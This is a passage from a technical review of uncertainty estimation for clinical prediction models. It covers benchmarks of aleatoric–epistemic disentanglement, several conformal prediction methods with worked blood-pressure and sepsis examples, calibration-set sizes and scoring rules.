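*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) reports the first large comparison, which tested 19 methods on classifying photographs. Twelve of them produced both an aleatoric and an epistemic estimate. The paper gives the rank correlation between these two estimates, which is 1 when both put the images in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. On ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 types of object, the correlation was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve.

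The two estimates should correlate somewhat, because ambiguous images are also rarer in ImageNet and so harder to learn. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated that this could explain a correlation of at most 0.45, and concluded that no method separated the two uncertainties. De Jong and colleagues object that correlation is the wrong test, because if noise and ignorance occur together, correct estimates of them must also correlate. The objection is sound in principle, but it doesn't explain the gap between 0.45 and 0.78.

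De Jong and colleagues instead changed one kind of uncertainty at a time. They trained networks on between 1% and 100% of the data, which should change only the epistemic estimate. Separately, they shuffled between 0% and 100% of the labels, which should mainly change the aleatoric estimate. They scored each method by how far four correlations were, on average, from their ideal values. Each estimate should have a correlation of 1 with the errors caused by its own kind of uncertainty and 0 with those caused by the other kind.

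A perfect score is 0. A method that reported total uncertainty as both estimates would score 0.5 if the total followed the errors perfectly, because its deviations would be 0, 0, 1 and 1. On recordings from a brain–computer interface, the only time series in the study, seven of the eight combinations of method and formula scored worse than 0.5. The exception was the entropy split with Flipout, a type of variational network, which scored 0.45. A deep ensemble with the entropy split scored 0.53.

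Results on photographs were better. On ImageNet, an ensemble with the entropy split scored 0.25. Its epistemic estimate hardly responded to shuffled labels (a correlation of 0.015), but its aleatoric estimate changed almost in step with the size of the training set (0.947). Starting from a network already trained on another task worsened an ensemble's score on a smaller collection of photographs from 0.33 to 0.55. Developers of medical networks often start this way when they have few patients, so they can't assume that results for networks trained from scratch apply to theirs.

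These are averages over whole datasets, and de Jong and colleagues acknowledge that a good average doesn't guarantee that the split is right for an individual case.

In *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation*, Christensen, Dahl and colleagues (2026) tested 19 combinations of methods on networks that outline lung nodules, throat tumors and structures at the back of the eye. The aleatoric estimate should predict where experts disagree about an outline, and the epistemic estimate should pick out scans from another device or with added distortion. In most combinations, each estimate was better than the other at its own task, and ensembles did best. In some networks, however, the epistemic estimate almost vanished, which left the total nearly equal to the aleatoric part. Christensen and colleagues caution that their measure compares how useful the estimates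 are and does not directly measure whether they depend on each other.

### Comparing the estimates with known uncertainty

None of these studies had the correct epistemic uncertainty for each case. In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) created data for which it could be calculated. They kept the inputs from 13 real datasets but simulated the outcomes, using randomly drawn functions plus noise of known size. Because they knew how the functions were drawn, they could work out which ones remained plausible given the training data, and how much those functions differed for each new case. Three families of functions, four patterns of noise and two ways of choosing the training cases gave 13 × 3 × 4 × 2 = 312 tasks.

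Their main epistemic target includes the error of the prediction as well as the spread of plausible functions:

epistemic uncertainty = variance of the plausible means + (prediction − average plausible mean)²

Suppose the data leave a patient's mean pressure uncertain, with plausible values averaging 120 mmHg and a standard deviation of 5. A network that predicts 128 then has an epistemic uncertainty of 89, which is the variance of 25 plus the squared difference of 64 between 128 and 120. If all the members of an ensemble predict about 128, their disagreement is almost zero, so it doesn't reveal the shared error that this target penalizes.

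The team tested 17 methods, including ensembles of networks, Gaussian processes and decision trees. The average rank correlation with the true values ranged from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic estimates and from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric ones. The two best methods were a Gaussian process method and a version of SNGP that also predicts noise. Evidential networks were among the worst. All the methods tracked the variance of the plausible means more closely than the full target, so they mostly failed to capture the errors in their own predictions.

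Wizgall and colleagues also measured *excess entanglement*, the correlation between a method's two estimates minus the correlation between the true values. The table gives it for five of the methods, first using only the variance of the plausible means as the true epistemic uncertainty, then using the full target.

| Method | Correlation between its two estimates | Excess, variance only | Excess, full target |
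|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.36 | −0.07 | +0.10 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.40 | −0.02 | +0.20 |
| SNGP with predicted noise | 0.46 | +0.04 | +0.17 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.50 | +0.08 | +0.24 |
| Evidential network | 0.57 | +0.15 | +0.35 |

The true noise and the variance of the plausible means had an average correlation of 0.42, so much of the apparent entanglement reflected a real relationship. By this measure, entanglement is a smaller problem than Mucsányi and colleagues' results suggested. But those results concerned classifiers, and all 312 tasks here were regression tasks. Regression may be an easier case because the variance split has no upper limit. The methods with the least entanglement were also not always the closest to the truth.

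Like the rankings discussed earlier, these correlations don't show whether the estimates are the right size. The simulated functions also limit the results, because methods did better when the functions resembled their assumptions. They also don't reproduce the gaps and drift in a patient's record.

### Sending cases to an expert or back for a new recording

For classifiers, this evidence counts against routing cases by whether their uncertainty is epistemic or aleatoric. In their review of biosignal research, de Jong and colleagues call van Gorp and colleagues' proposal infeasible with current methods, because nobody can be sure that a high estimate of either kind of uncertainty reflects that kind and not the other.

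Suppose five networks estimate the probability that a stretch of recording shows dreaming sleep as 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70%. The total entropy is 1 bit, with 0.94 bits from the average entropy of the five predictions and 0.06 bits from their disagreement. A rule based on the larger part would lead to a new recording. But the networks plainly disagree, and an expert might be able to identify the sleep stage in a minute by looking at the existing signal.

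Van Gorp and colleagues' framework is theoretical, so it gives a good reason for routing but no evidence that it works. Human scorers agree on only 82.6% of sleep stages on average. If scorers are interchangeable and work independently, even a perfect network could match a randomly chosen scorer at most 91% of the time (the square root of 0.826). *Automated sleep staging algorithms* (2022), an editorial published with the framework, asks whether automatic scoring has already reached the limit set by its human labels. If it has, training on more nights with the same kind of labels would do little to improve it.

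Researchers can also check the noise estimate against disagreement between scorers, which doesn't depend on the network. Mucsányi and colleagues did this with photographs that several people had labeled. For almost all the methods, the rank correlation between estimated uncertainty and human disagreement was only 0.37 to 0.46, although ties in the labels made a correlation of 1 impossible.

Until a team has shown that the split works on its own data, it is safer to send every uncertain classification to a clinician, who can see whether the recording is readable. Sending a clinician an unreadable recording wastes a few minutes, whereas repeating a readable one may mean another night in the laboratory for the patient. The case for using the split is stronger for forecasts of a value such as blood pressure, but the supporting evidence comes from simulated outcomes.

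### Rebalancing the two estimates

If an ensemble gets the proportions wrong, developers can try to correct them afterwards. The usual correction for a classifier, temperature scaling, divides every logit by one constant. This makes all the predictions more confident or all of them less confident. Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026), in *JUCAL*, use two constants instead:

new logit of network m = (average logit + c₂ × (logit of network m − average logit)) / c₁

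The constant c₁ works like an ordinary temperature, and c₂ scales the disagreement. The method tests many pairs of values and keeps the one with the lowest loss on held-out cases.

Suppose two networks both give a familiar patient a logit of 1, or a risk of 73%. For an unusual patient, the networks give logits of 0.5 and 1.5, and the average risk is 72%. With c₁ = 0.8 and c₂ = 3, the familiar patient's risk rises to 78%. The unusual patient's logits become −0.6 and 3.1, and the average risk falls to 65%. The correction makes one prediction more confident and the other less confident, which a single temperature can't do.

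On text classification, the method reduced the loss by up to 15% compared with the best existing corrections. Heiss and colleagues also compared ensembles trained on 10% and 100% of the data. In ensembles of 50 networks, the epistemic estimate was substantially lower with the full data on all six tasks, while the aleatoric estimate usually showed no consistent trend. This is the desired pattern, but the comparison varied only the amount of data, so it didn't test whether label noise affects the epistemic estimate.

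The method also can't reveal a mistake that all the networks share, because c₂ then has no disagreement to stretch. The held-out cases determine c₂, so if they include nobody on the new drug, they give no information about how much disagreement about such patients should count. Heiss and colleagues describe their results as preliminary. They tested the method on text and images, with fairly large sets of held-out cases that many hospitals would not have.

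### Tests a team can run

The simplest test is to remove training data. A team can retrain its method several times each on 10, 25, 50 and 100% of the patients and compare the average estimates on the same test patients. Only the epistemic estimate should fall as patients are added. De Jong and colleagues kept the class proportions constant and trained for more passes when there was less data, because the networks would otherwise have been undertrained on the smaller sets.

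Adding noise tests the opposite direction. If the true risk in a group is 10% and the team flips a random 20% of the labels, the recorded rate becomes 26%. The entropy should rise from 0.47 to 0.83 bits, and the epistemic estimate should hardly change. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) reports the result of such a test as the percentage rise in the epistemic estimate for each 1% rise in the aleatoric one. If the aleatoric estimate rises by 50% and the epistemic estimate by 10%, the ratio is 0.2.

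For blood pressure, however, a ratio near 0 would be a bad sign, because noisier outcomes do make the mean less certain. The average outcome of n similar patients has a variance of σ²/n. With 100 patients, doubling σ from 10 to 20 mmHg raises this variance from 1 to 4 mmHg², the same fourfold increase as in the noise variance. Mutual information, by contrast, is about 0.007 bits with 100 identical patients whether the event rate is 10% or 50%, because the greater uncertainty about a rate near 50% matters less to the prediction.

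A fairer test for blood pressure is to compare two training sets that should give the same epistemic uncertainty. One contains a quarter of the patients with their original outcomes. The other contains all the patients, with enough noise added to their outcomes to double σ (if σ was 10 mmHg, the noise needs a standard deviation of 17.3 mmHg). Since σ²/n is the same for both sets, the epistemic estimates should be about equal, while the predicted σ should be twice as large for the full set. The epistemic estimates are exactly equal only for simple averages, so a team should look for large differences between them.

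Young's example suggests a test in which the team leaves a whole group out of the training data, such as everyone on a particular drug. The team trains the network on increasing numbers of other patients and tracks the epistemic estimate for the missing group. If the estimate falls toward the level for patients like those in the training data while the errors in the missing group stay large, it is responding to the size of the training set rather than to what the network has learned about the drug. The team can then add a few dozen patients from the missing group to the training data and check that both the estimate and the errors fall.

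With simulated outcomes, a team can check the estimates for individual patients. Following Wizgall and colleagues, it can keep its real patient records and generate the outcomes from a known function with known noise. It should compare both the size and the ranking of the estimates with the true values.

A team that wants to use the two estimates to choose between an expert reading and a new recording can also test that choice directly. It can obtain both for a random sample of uncertain sleep recordings, regardless of the network's estimates, and have a separate panel judge which one settled the question. If expert readings help just as often when the estimated uncertainty is mainly aleatoric as when it is mainly epistemic, the split gives no basis for choosing between an expert reading and a new recording.

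## Building intervals with a coverage guarantee

Conformal prediction sets the width of prediction intervals from a model's errors on past patients. It guarantees the stated coverage on average if new patients are like the past ones. The guarantee holds even if the network's uncertainty estimates are too large or too small, or don't separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty.

### Split conformal prediction

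Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, call split conformal prediction the most widely used version. For a blood pressure forecast, it works like this:

1. Train the network on one group of patients.
2. Forecast the pressure of n other patients, the calibration set, and record the size of each error, ignoring its sign.
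3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest. For a coverage of 1 − α, calculate (n + 1)(1 − α), round up to a whole number k, and take the kth smallest error, q.
4. For each new patient, report the interval from the forecast minus q to the forecast plus q.

With 99 calibration patients and a 90% target, k is (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. If the 90th smallest error is 18 mmHg, a patient with a forecast of 120 mmHg gets an interval from 102 to 138 mmHg.

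The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that the order of the patients carries no information. When the new patient's still unknown error is ranked with the 99 calibration errors, it is therefore equally likely to take any of the 100 places (ignoring ties). The interval misses the new reading only if the new error is larger than the 90th smallest calibration error, which puts it in one of the last ten places. The chance of this is 10 in 100, so coverage is 90%. Rounding k up raises coverage by less than 1/(n + 1).

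This argument assumes nothing about the network or the shape of the errors' distribution. If the network predicts poorly, the intervals are wide but still reach the target coverage. However, the network must not be trained on the calibration patients, because its errors on patients it has memorized would be smaller than its errors on new ones. The calibration set also needs at least 9 patients for 90% coverage, 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%. With eight patients and a 90% target, k is 9, but there are only eight errors, so the interval has to be infinitely wide.

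The hospital also has to fix the target before it sees the data. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Adaptive Coverage Policies in Conformal Prediction*, give the example of a physician who gets a list of seven possible diagnoses at 99% coverage and would prefer three at 98%. Lowering the target after seeing the list invalidates the guarantee. They offer a version that lets the physician choose afterwards, with a weaker guarantee that the ratio of the actual miss rate to the stated one is at most 1 on average. This version compares each error with the average error instead of using ranks. The loss of precision is large for a blood pressure forecast, although they call it slight. With 99 calibration patients and a fixed 90% target, their basic interval extends 11 times the average error on each side, compared with about twice the average error for the standard interval if the errors are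 Gaussian.

### Different widths for different patients

The basic procedure gives every patient an interval of the same width, as Wang, Henderson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Trustworthy Vital Sign Forecasting*. A normalized score lets the width vary by dividing each calibration error by u, an estimate of the patient's uncertainty. The procedure then sorts these ratios instead of the errors and takes the kth smallest as q. The interval for a new patient is the forecast plus or minus q times that patient's u.

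Suppose a network predicts a noise standard deviation of 5 mmHg for stable patients and 20 mmHg for those in shock, and the 90th smallest of 99 ratios of absolute error to predicted standard deviation is 2.4. The intervals extend 12 mmHg on either side of the prediction for stable patients and 48 mmHg for those in shock. If the predicted standard deviations were correct and the errors Gaussian, that ratio would be about 1.64, so the network's estimates were typically about a third too small.

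An ensemble's total standard deviation can also serve as u. It was 11.3 mmHg in the earlier example with five networks, so with q = 2.4 the interval extends about 27 mmHg each way. Multiplying by q corrects the total width, but we can't tell from it whether the noise estimates were too low or the networks shared a mistake that their disagreement didn't reflect. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes prediction intervals as merging aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

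Using only the disagreement as u would be risky. If the networks happen to agree about a patient, that patient would get a very narrow interval, even if their pressure fluctuates as much as anyone's. Average coverage would still be 90%, but many of the intervals that miss the true value would be for such patients.

Conformalized quantile regression starts from a network that predicts a lower and an upper quantile. Its score is the distance by which the reading falls outside the predicted range, and it is negative for a reading inside:

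score = max(lower quantile − reading, reading − upper quantile)

If the network predicts quantiles of 100 and 130 mmHg, a reading of 95 has a score of 5 and a reading of 110 has a score of −10. The procedure takes the kth smallest score, q, as before and moves both ends outward by q. With q = 4, the interval becomes 96 to 134. If q is negative, the original intervals were too wide and the procedure narrows them.

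Angelopoulos and Bates generally prefer this method to normalized scores because the network learns the quantiles used to build the interval. But the correction is the same number of mmHg for every patient. If the predicted ranges are 2 mmHg too narrow at each end for stable patients and 20 mmHg too narrow for those in shock, no single correction can fix both. A normalized score would handle this better if the errors were roughly proportional to u.

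When only low pressure matters, the score can be the signed difference between the forecast and the reading (forecast minus reading). With 99 calibration patients and a 95% target, subtracting the 95th smallest score from a new patient's forecast gives a lower bound that 95% of readings should exceed.

The procedure also works for categories, such as sleep stages. The score can be 1 minus the network's probability for the correct stage. If q is 0.7, the prediction set contains every stage with a probability of at least 0.3. A stretch of recording with probabilities of 0.5 for dreaming sleep, 0.35 for light sleep and 0.15 for deep sleep gets the set {dreaming, light}. For a yes-or-no event such as sepsis, a set that contains both answers is no help, so a risk interval is needed instead.

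### Venn–Abers intervals for risks

In *Venn-Abers Predictors*, Vovk and Petej (2012) introduced a related method that gives two probabilities for each patient. It uses isotonic regression, which sorts the calibration patients by the network's risk score and groups them so that the event rate never falls as the score rises. Isotonic regression merges two neighboring groups whenever the higher-scoring one has the lower event rate. Each patient's corrected risk is the event rate in their group.

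The Venn–Abers method adds the new patient to the calibration set and runs isotonic regression twice. The first run labels the new patient as not having the event and gives a risk p₀. The second labels the patient as having it and gives a higher risk, p₁. Suppose the patient joins a group of 49 calibration patients, 9 of whom developed sepsis, and the group stays the same in both runs. Then p₀ is 9/50 = 18% and p₁ is 10/50 = 20%. With only 9 calibration patients in the group, 2 of whom developed sepsis, the range would be 20 to 30%.

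Vovk and Petej prove that one of the two probabilities is perfectly calibrated. The proof again uses exchangeability. If the new patient's label is correct, the patient is equally likely to be any member of the group, so the chance of sepsis equals the group's event rate. The calibrated probability is therefore p₁ if the patient develops sepsis and p₀ if not, and we can't tell which until the outcome is known.

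This is much weaker than a guarantee that the range contains the patient's risk, although *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) describes it as one. The range shows only how much one more patient would change the estimate. In the group with 9 events among 49 patients, the Venn–Abers range is 18 to 20%, while an ordinary 95% confidence interval for the event rate is far wider, at about 10 to 31%. *Distribution-free binary classification* (2020) likewise concludes that a range guaranteed to be approximately calibrated would have to be wider than the Venn range. Even the group's exact event rate may differ from the patient's risk, because a group with a rate of 20% could be half patients at 5% risk and half patients at 35%.

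The method is still useful for correcting a classifier's probabilities. The formula p₁/(1 − p₀ + p₁) combines the two values into one, which is 19.6% in the first example. Vovk and Petej tested this on nine standard datasets with six types of classifier and found that it usually improved the predictions. They recommend also keeping the two original values, because a wide gap between them is a sign that the estimate depends on very few patients. A narrow gap does not by itself justify treating the range as a risk interval.

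### Average coverage and coverage within groups

The conformal guarantee applies only to average coverage across all patients, so coverage in a subgroup can still be poor. Suppose 10% of patients are in shock, and forecast errors have a standard deviation of 16.4 mmHg in these patients and 5 mmHg in the rest, who are stable. If every interval extends 9.8 mmHg each way, coverage is 95% for stable patients and 45% for patients in shock, and the average is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%.

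The usual remedy is to calibrate each group separately, a method called Mondrian or group-balanced conformal prediction. The half-width for patients in shock then depends only on the model's errors on calibration patients in shock. In this example, the half-widths would be about 8 mmHg for stable patients and 27 mmHg for those in shock, and coverage would be 90% in both groups. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates prove in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) that the guarantee holds within each group under this method. The hospital has to choose the groups in advance and needs enough calibration patients in each.

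### Why no method can guarantee coverage for every profile

Conditional coverage means 90% coverage among people with exactly the same age, symptoms and test results. No method can guarantee this without further assumptions when the inputs vary continuously. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) cites earlier proofs that the intervals would have to be infinitely wide on average.

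To see why, take one patient's profile and any pressure, such as 200 mmHg. Patients with almost exactly this profile might always have a pressure of 200 but be so rare that the calibration set includes none. To guarantee 90% coverage for them, a method has to include 200 in this patient's interval at least 90% of the time. The calibration data would look the same whether or not this group exists, so the method has to include 200 in either case. The same argument applies to every other pressure. Angelopoulos and colleagues conclude that such a method can do no better than ignoring the data, for example by giving 90% of patients an interval that contains every possible pressure and the rest an empty one.

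Barber and colleagues then weakened the requirement to 95% coverage in every subgroup that makes up at least a tenth of patients. Ordinary intervals with 99.5% coverage achieve this. They miss only 0.5% of all readings, so even if all the misses fell in one tenth of the patients, coverage there would be 95%. With Gaussian errors, these intervals are 43% wider than ordinary 95% intervals. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do substantially better if it has to protect every possible subgroup. A method can instead protect a limited list of groups, or assume that the outcome changes smoothly with the inputs.

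A similar obstacle arises in guaranteeing intervals for a patient's risk. Suppose 20% of a hospital's patients develop sepsis, and no two patients have the same profile. Every patient might have had a 20% risk. Or a fifth of them might have been certain to develop sepsis and the rest certain not to, with no pattern linking profiles to outcomes. The records would look the same in both cases.

A method that guarantees, without further assumptions, that its intervals contain the risk for 90% of patients has to work in both cases. If the intervals never reached 100%, they would miss the fifth of patients who were certain to develop sepsis, which is more than the 10% they are allowed to miss. Since the records don't show which patients these are, at least half of all the intervals have to run from 0 to 100%, however many patients the hospital has. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage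 control* (2025) lists several impossibility proofs for the average outcome at given inputs, which for a yes-or-no event is the risk. A useful risk interval therefore has to rely on assumptions, such as Sui and colleagues' smoothness assumption, or describe the event rate in a group instead of the risk for one profile.

### How many calibration patients are enough

The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets a hospital might have drawn, but most hospitals calibrate once and then use the same intervals for many patients. If the calibration patients happened to be easy to predict, all those intervals will be too narrow.

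For independent patients, Angelopoulos and colleagues give the standard deviation of the actual coverage as approximately √(α(1 − α)/(n + 2)). With 99 calibration patients and a 90% target, this is √(0.09/101), or about 3 percentage points. The table shows how coverage varies between calibration sets of different sizes.

| Calibration patients | Standard deviation of coverage (points) | Chance that coverage is below 85% |
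|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.3 | 20% |
| 19 | 6.5 | 20% |
| 99 | 3.0 | 6% |
| 200 | 2.1 | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.9 | Under 0.1% |

Angelopoulos and Bates consider about 1,000 calibration cases enough for most purposes. But if the hospital calibrates separately for the 10% of patients who are in shock, only about 100 of the 1,000 cases will be in that group, and coverage for those patients will again vary by about 3 points.

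Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, argue that medical researchers often overlook this. Papers commonly advertise that conformal guarantees hold for a calibration set of any size, which may encourage clinicians to rely on very small ones. They trained a network to classify nine types of tissue in microscope images of the colon, then calibrated it many times with a coverage target of 90%. With 10 calibration images, 19% of the calibrations gave coverage below 85%, almost exactly as the theory predicts. With 200 images, this shortfall disappeared.

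They prefer a guarantee that applies to the one calibration set a hospital has. This guarantee consists of a minimum coverage and the probability that intervals built from a calibration set will achieve it. A hospital can obtain one by using a larger error from the sorted list. With 99 independent patients, using the 94th smallest error instead of the 90th gives a 94% chance that coverage is at least 90%. If the errors are Gaussian, this widens the intervals by about 14%. With fewer than 22 patients, even the largest error can't give a 90% chance of at least 90% coverage.

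Kladny and colleagues say that this kind of guarantee becomes useful only with very large calibration sets. That seems too pessimistic for a hospital that can accept intervals 14% wider, although it would need 99 patients in every group it calibrates separately. Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues propose a similar guarantee for engineering models, where there are often only a few calibration cases for each aircraft part. These guarantees require patients to be independent, which is a stronger assumption than exchangeability.

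### Forecasts over several hours

Time series make it easy to overestimate the effective size of the calibration set. Suppose 99 patients each contribute 100 hourly forecasts. The 9,900 errors aren't exchangeable with those of a new patient, because errors from the same patient resemble each other. If each patient's error stays nearly the same across all 100 forecasts, the 9,900 errors contain little more information than 99. Coverage would then vary by about 3 percentage points between calibration sets, not the 0.3 points that the formula gives for 9,900 independent cases.

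The exchangeable unit is therefore the patient, not the time window. One simple solution is to pick one window at random from each calibration patient. The guarantee then applies to a randomly chosen window from a new patient. All windows from one patient also have to be in the same set, either training or calibration.

Stankevičiūtė, Alaa and van der Schaar (2021), in *Conformal Time-Series Forecasting*, treat each patient's whole series as one case. Their method forecasts several steps ahead and guarantees, with at least a chosen probability, that all the readings will fall inside their intervals. It does this by dividing the allowance for errors equally among the steps. For 12 hourly forecasts and a 90% target, each hour gets a twelfth of the 10% allowance, or about 0.83%. The chance of any miss is then at most 10%, even if misses at different hours never coincide.

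Dividing the allowance requires many more calibration patients. For each hour, the method sorts the n patients' errors from smallest to largest and uses the one at position (n + 1)(1 − 0.1/12), rounded up, as the interval's half-width. This is the largest error when there are 119 patients. If there are fewer, the position exceeds n and the intervals are infinitely wide, a problem that *Conformal Prediction with Temporal Quantile Adjustments* (2022) raises for long series. Forecasting every minute for 12 hours would require at least 7,199 patients to keep the intervals finite.

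Stankevičiūtė and colleagues tested the method on intensive care patients' white blood cell counts, forecast two days ahead, and on brain recordings, forecast ten steps ahead. With a 90% target, the intervals contained every value in the forecast period for 94.0% of the blood count forecasts and 96.5% of the brain recording forecasts. Without dividing the allowance, these rates fell to 89.0% and 59.4%. Dividing it matters a lot for longer forecasts, but makes the intervals wider than necessary when misses tend to happen together.

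They also forecast daily COVID-19 cases in British districts for 50 days, using 100 districts for calibration. Their formula requires at least 499 calibration districts for a 50-day forecast, so with 100 it would have given infinitely wide intervals. The reported intervals were finite, so the guarantee can't have applied to them. Coverage was 89.7%, close to the target, but varied considerably between runs.

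*Conformal Prediction Intervals with Temporal Dependence* (2022) criticizes the method for ignoring temporal information when setting intervals for different steps. For example, a large error in the first hour doesn't widen the same patient's interval for the second hour.

### Biomarkers measured at random times

The allowance doesn't have to be divided if each patient contributes a single score for the whole series. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Prediction of Randomly-Timed Biomarker Trajectories with Conformal Bands* (Tassopoulou, Stamouli and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to patients who visit the clinic at irregular times. The method divides the error at each visit by the predicted standard deviation for that time, and the patient's score is the largest of these ratios.

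Suppose a patient's errors at three visits are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 units, and the predicted standard deviations are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The ratios are 1, 1 and 1.8, so the score is 1.8. If the procedure gives q = 2.2, a new patient's band extends 2.2 predicted standard deviations on either side of the forecast at every time. The band contains all of the patient's readings with at least 90% probability, although nobody knows the visit times in advance. This guarantee requires new patients' visit schedules to be like those of the calibration patients.

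The researchers forecast the volumes of two brain structures, the hippocampus and the ventricles, which change as Alzheimer's disease progresses. They combined data on 2,200 people from two long-running studies and tested five types of model. Without conformal calibration, two models' bands had more than 90% coverage and the other three had less. After calibration, all five reached the target.

Coverage was still below 90% in several groups, including people with mild cognitive impairment, people with two copies of a gene variant linked to Alzheimer's, and Asian participants. Calibrating each group separately raised coverage to the target. But all these results are averages over ten random divisions of the data, so it is hard to tell from them how far coverage in a small group might fall after a single calibration. The researchers calibrated for one characteristic at a time and left combinations,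 such as Black women aged 55 to 65, to future work.

They then used the bands to identify people with mild cognitive impairment who would develop Alzheimer's. The usual score is the predicted rate at which the hippocampus shrinks. They replaced it with the fastest rate within the band, which raises the score of people with uncertain forecasts. With one of the models, this increased the share of future Alzheimer's patients that the score flagged from 74.0% to 91.5%, but the share of flagged people who developed the disease fell from 43.2% to 39.5%.

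It is doubtful that the 17.5-point increase is a benefit of uncertainty calibration, although the study presents it as one. The group consisted of 258 people who developed Alzheimer's and 462 who did not. If the percentages apply to all of them, the new score found about 45 more future patients but also raised about 110 more false alarms. Flagging everyone would have been correct for 36%, not much worse than 39.5%. Most of the increase also didn't depend on conformal calibration, since the share of future patients flagged rose from 67.1% to 88.4% with the same model's uncalibrated bands.

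### Adjusting the level after each miss

Some patients change so much during their stay that past errors are a poor guide to future ones. Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès proposed in 2021, handles this by adjusting the intervals after every reading. It replaces the fixed error rate α with a working rate aₜ, which it updates with the formula

aₜ₊₁ = aₜ + γ(α − missₜ)

Here missₜ is 1 if the last interval missed the reading and 0 if it didn't, and γ sets the size of the adjustment. With α = 10% and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers the working rate from 10% to 9.1%, which widens the next interval. A hit instead raises it to 10.1%, which narrows the next interval slightly, so it takes nine hits to cancel out one miss.

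The proof doesn't require exchangeability. If the working rate falls below 0, the interval becomes infinitely wide and can't miss, so the rate rises again. If it exceeds 1, the interval is empty and always misses, so the rate falls. The working rate therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up all the updates shows that the share of misses after T readings differs from α by

(a₁ − aₜ₊₁)/(γT), with t = T

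Since the top of this fraction is bounded, the difference shrinks toward zero as T grows.

For a single patient, this can take too long. If the working rate starts at 10% and γ is 0.01, the formula guarantees that the share of misses is within 9.1 percentage points of the target after 1,000 hourly readings, and within 0.9 points after 10,000. After a two-day stay with 48 readings, it guarantees only that no more than a third of the intervals missed. A larger γ tightens the guarantee sooner but makes the interval widths fluctuate more. The long-run average can also hide failures at the worst moments. If a patient is unstable a tenth of the time, the intervals could miss every reading during those hours and still have 90% coverage overall.

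*Adaptive Conformal Predictions for Time Series* still recommends the method for time series in general and offers a version that doesn't require choosing γ. Its real-world test used electricity prices, a much longer series than most hospital stays provide. Xu and Xie (2021), in *Conformal Prediction Interval for Dynamic Time-Series*, instead build intervals for a single series from an ensemble of models trained on resampled data. Coverage is only approximate, and the theory assumes that errors far apart in time are nearly independent. That assumption may be reasonable for a stable patient wearing a monitor for weeks, but it is harder to defend when one complication affects the rest of a short stay.

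## Choosing a method for clinical time series

Ensembles, dropout, quantile regression and conformal prediction can all produce a 95% interval, so a hospital has to compare them on the same patients. Bench, Pfeffer and colleagues compared eight techniques on the kind of signals that wearables record (*A Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification Techniques in Deep Learning*, 2025). They found that the best technique depended on the score, so their results are hard to interpret without knowing what each score measures.

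### Scores for intervals and distributions

Coverage has to be judged together with interval width, which can make two methods hard to rank. For example, one might cover 95% of readings with intervals 44 mmHg wide, and another 92% with intervals 38 mmHg wide.

The *interval score* combines coverage and width in one number. For a target coverage of 1 − α, it is

score = width + (2/α) × distance by which the reading falls outside the interval

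and lower is better. At 95% coverage, α is 0.05, so each mmHg outside costs 40 points. An interval from 98 to 142 mmHg scores 44 if it contains the reading, but 164 if the reading is 95. An interval from 90 to 150 scores 60 in both cases.

This score favors correct intervals. Lowering the bottom of every interval by 1 mmHg adds 1 to each width but reduces the penalty by 40 whenever the reading is still lower, so it lowers the average score as long as more than 1 in 40 readings fall below the interval. The same applies at the top, so the average score is lowest when 2.5% of readings fall below the interval and 2.5% above it. Statisticians call a score *proper* if the true distribution, or its true quantiles, get the best average score. This score and the Gaussian loss are both proper.

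The *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS) judges a whole predictive distribution. It equals twice the average pinball loss over all quantile levels. For a Gaussian forecast, with z = (y − μ)/σ, it is

CRPS = σ × [z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π]

where φ is the density of the standard Gaussian and Φ is the probability of a value below z. The result is in the units of the outcome. If a forecast is wrong by 10 mmHg, its CRPS is 7.3 mmHg with a σ of 5, 6.0 with a σ of 10 and 6.6 with a σ of 20. A point estimate scores 10, the size of its error.

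The CRPS depends much more on accuracy than on σ. Suppose errors are Gaussian and a network predicts half the correct σ for every patient. Its 95% intervals contain 67% of readings, but its average CRPS is only 8% worse than with the correct σ. A hospital that looked only at the CRPS could easily miss that the intervals are too narrow.

### Calibration error for classes and for variances

For a classifier, the most common measure is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). It groups predictions by confidence, the probability of the predicted class, and averages the gap between each group's average confidence and its share of correct predictions, weighted by group size. Suppose a network classifies 600 recordings with an average confidence of 95% and gets 90% right, and another 400 with an average confidence of 70% and gets 60% right. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07.

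A network can have a low ECE and still be unable to tell patients apart. ECE also doesn't show whether a poorly calibrated network is overconfident or underconfident. De Jong and colleagues recommend also reporting the net calibration error, which does show this.

For forecasts of a value, the *expected normalized calibration error* (ENCE) summarizes the earlier check of σ within groups as a single number. Cases are sorted by predicted variance and divided into groups. If the typical predicted σ in a group is 10 mmHg and the typical error is 12 mmHg, the group's calibration error is 2/10 = 0.2. The ENCE is the average of these errors over the groups. Even a perfectly calibrated model will show some gap between predicted σ and actual error by chance, and these gaps are larger in smaller groups. Bench and colleagues point out that the ENCE can grow with the number of groups and is sensitive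 to outliers. It is safest to compare ENCE values only when they come from the same test data and the same number of groups.

### Detecting atrial fibrillation from the wrist

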